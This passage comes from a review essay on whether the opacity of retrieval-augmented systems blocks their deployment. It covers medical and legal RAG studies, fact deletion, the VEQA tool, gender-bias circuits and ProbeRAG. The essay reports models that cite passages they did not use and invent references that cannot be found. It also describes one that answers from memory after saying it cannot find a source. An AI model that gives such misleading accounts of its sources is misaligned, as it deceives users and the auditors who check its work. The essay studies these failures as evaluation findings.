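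The rates also depend on how far off the replacement is. In Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers counted as remembered when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Because the same model can use a plausible passage but answer from memory when the passage is implausible, the rate for altered passages may not apply to unaltered ones. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the passage's number, the number from memory and a statement that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages, although memory had clearly contributed.

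In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. The table shows how well different methods separated the two groups, averaged over six models and scored with the same measure used for ReDeEP.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Comparing predictions with and without passages, at the number itself | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
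| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Checking whether a passage supports the answer | 0.51 |

They ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.51 with 64 runs per claim, compared with 0.54 for leave-one-out.

The support checker's failure in this experiment mainly shows that it was poor at spotting wrong numbers. Abbas and colleagues instead argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. But they had removed the original number from every passage, so no citation could agree with a remembered answer, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction. Their explanation does apply to unaltered passages, where even a perfect support checker could not tell a remembered answer from a copied one.

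The best method also has a serious weakness, because it mostly detects whether the model already knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. Among these 220 claims, the AUC fell to 0.65. At best, 45% of the answers the method flagged as remembered were actually remembered, so users who acted on its warnings would mostly have checked sound citations.

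## Whether opacity prevents deployment and improvement

Zhu and colleagues wrote that real-world applications need the interpretability that pretrained models lack. Shao, Sun and colleagues made a similar point in *Visual Explanation for Open-domain Question Answering with BERT*, and added that engineers also need interpretability to improve the models. Both claims are now easier to test, because doctors and lawyers use retrieval-augmented products and researchers have used findings about the internals of retrievers and readers to try to fix them.

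### What an operator needs

The operator, meaning the company or hospital that runs the system, has to trace a wrong answer to the component at fault, correct or delete facts, and give users a justification they can check.

Ordinary testing can usually find the faulty component without access to hidden states. Suppose a hospital's system states the wrong dose of a drug. An engineer can check whether the right dose is in the collection, and then whether the retriever returned that passage. If it did, the engineer can run the reader again with only that passage. A right answer would suggest that the other passages caused the error, while a wrong answer would suggest that the reader did. If the retriever missed the passage, the engineer can shorten or reword it and compare the retriever's scores, as Fayyaz and colleagues did.

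The justification an answer needs depends on who is asking. A lawyer needs a source that supports the statement, and can check this by reading the cited case. The law is the same whether or not that case caused the model to make the statement. An auditor checking whether the system repeats outdated facts from memory needs to know what caused the statement, which a citation can't show because a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

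### Why deleting a document may not delete the fact

Deleting a document removes its text from the collection. The operator should also delete its vector, since an attacker may be able to recover text from it. But neither step changes the reader's weights, which may hold facts from the document that the reader learned in pretraining. The weights don't record which document changed which number, so the operator can't simply reverse those changes.

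In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), an evaluation of legal research products, ChatGPT sometimes replied that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, then answered from its own knowledge. These answers earned partial credit, but the same behavior would be a serious failure if the source were missing because someone had asked the operator to delete personal information.

Correcting a fact is easier than deleting one, because a corrected passage can override the reader's memory. After a deletion, the operator can ask about the fact in several ways and block any answer that still contains it. These tests can show that the fact remains, but they can't prove it is gone, because another wording might bring it out. Opaque weights are therefore a problem for an operator who has to guarantee deletion.

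The problem doesn't arise with facts that were never in the training text, such as a hospital's own patient records. It also doesn't arise with an extractive reader, because the reader can only return words from the passages it receives.

### Where a medical system loses the evidence

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025, since revised) followed medical evidence through each stage of a RAG system in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used expert answers to list 1,924 facts that good answers must include.

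MedCPT, a dense retriever trained on PubMed searches, found 16 passages for each question. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B then answered with and without those passages. Nine medical students judged the passages and citations, and nine residents and fellows judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them or whether it had used retrieval. Together they made 80,482 judgments.

The retriever failed to provide most of the evidence the models needed. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

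The models then chose poorly from the passages they received. Fewer than half of the passages they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited 27.4%. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage. The researchers searched for a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of them.

Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers without a false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o, a drop of 12 answers out of 200, and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. When the passages lacked a required fact, Llama often left out information it had given without retrieval, so its coverage of such facts fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true, so small differences in factuality mean little.

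Kim and colleagues used these findings to choose two fixes. To improve the search, they had the model answer the question first and used its reasoning and answer as the query. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments. This filter checked the top 256 passages and kept the highest-ranked ones it accepted, up to 32. The table shows average accuracy on 2,374 questions from five other medical test sets.

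| Passages given to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Top 32, ordinary search | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Filter only | 57.8% | 67.0% |
| New search query only | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Both | 60.5% | 68.6% |

Explicit filtering raised the smaller model's score by 1.8 points and the larger one's by 0.3, while the new query raised both by more. GPT-5.4 did best without any passages, scoring 82.5%, compared with 79.9% with ordinary retrieval and 81.5% with both filtering and the new query. These test sets rarely cover new guidelines, local protocols or a patient's own records, where Kim and colleagues expect retrieval to be most useful.

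The repairs didn't make the citations reliable. In a small set of published clinical cases, 36.3% of the passages Llama cited were still irrelevant after both repairs.

The study is good evidence that people can find and reduce failures without examining a network's internals, although it took a lot of expert labour. The experts compared citations with the facts a good answer needs, so they couldn't tell whether a model had used the passages it cited.

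### Error rates in legal research tools

Some legal research companies had promised citations free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested their products and found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries correctly and with proper support, compared with 41% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024), the hallucination rates were 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error.

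Both products hallucinated less than GPT-4. The published version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) concludes that the companies overstated their claims, and that such claims are hard to check because the products are closed. Some of this opacity comes from company policy rather than from neural networks, since a company could show outsiders which passages its retriever returned.

beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about these results because the study seems to have tested older versions of the products. It also describes an April 2026 decision in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

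In Vals AI's 2025 test, a more recent check on commercial products, lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 questions about US law. Three specialist products were 78 to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. On an overall score that also covered source quality and presentation, the four products got 74 to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The specialist products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for their sources.

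*Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing from the test, so the results don't show whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw improved. Companies could also withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer.

The most recent successor, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), covers eight research systems rather than commercial products. They combined two retrievers with four language models and answered questions about the EU's data protection law and a French-language civil code. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of the answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. With GPT-5 as the reader, the rate on data protection questions was 20.1% with BM25 and 36.2% with the dense retriever E5, so an operator could choose between the retrievers from the outputs alone.

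The lowest figure is doubtful. Das and colleagues report that 8.3% of one system's answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, but also that 16.6% contained a contradicted claim. By their definitions, the second group should be part of the first.

### How far checking can contain the errors

Opacity hasn't prevented deployment. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. Wide use doesn't show that the tools are safe, and courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Hicks recommends checking AI's work against court records, which doesn't require knowing how the model produced it.

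It is easy to check whether a cited case exists, but harder to tell whether it supports the claim attached to it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a case supports a claim depends on details such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A checker therefore has to read the case in context, which takes time and some legal knowledge.

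Automated checkers help but make many mistakes. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, as an agent that could look things up, had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly three in five of its warnings were false alarms. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. Liu and colleagues warn that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage.

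People who see opacity as a serious obstacle can point out that testing covers only the questions someone thought to ask. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes evaluations of legal AI as snapshots that appear slowly while the products change quickly. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with and without retrieval whenever the model, retriever, collection or intended use changes. If engineers understood why a system fails, they might be able to predict its behaviour on untested questions.

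Such predictions would be valuable, but research on internals hasn't yet made them dependable. Vast and colleagues found that the most important parts of some rerankers differ from one dataset to another, and Li, Chen and Tong found attention heads that switch between favouring memory and favouring the passage. An operator who relied on these explanations would still need to test the system after each change. For now, testing and source-checking are the better protection when a person has time to verify the answer. They protect much less well when the system acts on an answer immediately, or when an answer omits something the reader wouldn't know to look for.

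### What a visual diagnosis tool added

Engineers can also improve a system by testing its outputs, as Oh and Thorne did by using the known answers to find and remove harmful passages. Examining models' internals has helped too. Decoding DPR's vectors led Ram and colleagues to their repair for forgotten words, and Latent Terms improved Contriever's search by using its token states.

Shao and colleagues built a tool called VEQA to help engineers find such improvements. It uses gradients to estimate how much each word contributes to the output of DPR's retriever and reader. A user starts with groups of questions, such as those beginning "who played", then opens one question and compares the important words in its passages. Another view shows how connections between words build up from layer to layer.

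Six language-processing experts, including one co-author, took part in the evaluation. One expert asked VEQA "who played in the first fifty shades of grey". The retriever ranked a passage containing the answer third, and the reader moved it to first. The word "film" in the passage's title was important to the retriever. The expert took this as a sign that the retriever had linked "played" to a film rather than the novel.

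Another expert compared two versions of DPR. The newer version was trained on additional hard negatives that the older one had ranked highly, and its top-20 accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 80.1% for the older one. VEQA showed that the older version relied heavily on words in passage titles, while about half of the newer version's most important words were in the passage body. The expert suggested limiting attention to titles during training.

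The finding explains a gain that DPR's developers had already made without VEQA. Shao and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the expert's suggestion by training a new model. An engineer could also check the explanation without examining the model's internals, by deleting the titles and measuring how much each version's accuracy falls.

The experts praised the tool, but they needed 20 to 50 minutes to learn it, and the two who were unfamiliar with this kind of question answering found it difficult. So far, the tool has been useful for suggesting what to test next.

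### Tracing and steering gender bias

Removing a bias may not require knowing where it comes from. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026), Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff traced gender bias through five dense retrievers. They used 118 searches where gender should not matter, such as how to become a CEO. Each search had one relevant and one irrelevant document, each in male, female and neutral versions. They copied internal values from one version to another to find what caused the differences in score.

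The signal was already in the vectors for the gendered words before the first layer. In most of the models, a few attention heads in the last two layers then carried it to the final vector. Replacing those heads' outputs with average values reduced the differences in score, but not for some of the most affected pairs. In those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the search, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?" The same heads therefore also match words between the search and the document.

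The researchers next tried to steer one retriever on a sample of 100 documents, using a vector built from the male and female versions. Adding the vector at the late attention heads favoured female versions with one sign and male versions with the other. Adding it to the input vectors shrank the differences with either sign. A vector that represented only gender should have had opposite effects when its sign was flipped, so changing the input vectors may just have added noise. The researchers leave that possibility open.

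The researchers used their patching results directly to choose where to steer the model. But they haven't shown that steering produces a better search engine, because they don't report how it affected the ranking of relevant documents. They describe it as a proof of concept that needs more testing before deployment. Earlier researchers had already found the bias by comparing scores, and had reduced it by changing the training data or the loss, though this sometimes made the model less accurate.

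The circuit is most useful as a warning that switching off the "gender heads" could damage word matching, and that a test of bias alone wouldn't detect the damage.

### Training attention with a probe

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) offers the strongest evidence that an internal signal can improve a reader. Its method, ProbeRAG, tries to make the reader follow passages that contradict its memory. GPT-4o first splits the passages into single statements, and a similarity search keeps those closest to the question. A probe then uses the reader's hidden state for each statement to predict whether the statement conflicts with what the reader has stored. ProbeRAG puts tags around the conflicting statements and trains the reader with this loss:

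L = (1 − λ) · L_answer + λ · L_attention

L_answer is the usual loss for predicting the answer's words. L_attention is the average of 1 − aᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the weight that a later token i gives to token j in a tagged statement. Training lowers L_attention by increasing these weights. If two of them are 0.2 and 0.4, L_attention is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Accuracy was highest when λ was between 0.1 and 0.3, so more attention to the conflict wasn't always better.

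The researchers varied the probe's quality to see whether it mattered. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on FaithEval, which tests whether models follow the text they receive.

| Probe | Probe's accuracy | Reader's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 |
| Random | 49.6% | 60.3 |
| Weak | 56.4% | 65.7 |
| Standard | 86.7% | 74.4 |
| Strong | 87.4% | 76.3 |

ProbeRAG's gain depends on the information in the hidden states. Llama scored 66.9 with the full text and without any of ProbeRAG's steps, so the method helped only when the probe was accurate. Removing the ordinary text filter lowered the score from 74.4 to 62.1, so the filter was just as important as the probe.

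CANOE, which trains a model by rewarding answers that are faithful to the text, achieved part of ProbeRAG's improvement without a probe, scoring 71.6 with Llama. ProbeRAG's lead was larger with Mistral-7B, at 74.9 against 64.1. Some of ProbeRAG's advantage came from using GPT-4o to split the passages. When a small open model split them instead, ProbeRAG's score with Llama fell to 70.3, slightly below CANOE's.

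An operator also doesn't always want a higher score. Several of the tests contain false statements, and the reader is counted as right when it repeats them. Repeating them makes sense if the operator trusts the collection more than the model's memory, but it would make the system easier to mislead if outsiders could add documents.

An engineer could look for the same conflicts without a probe by asking the reader the question with no passages, then tagging any statement in the passages that contradicts its answer. If training on those tags worked as well, the gain would depend on detecting when a passage disagrees with the reader's memory, but not on reading the model's hidden states.
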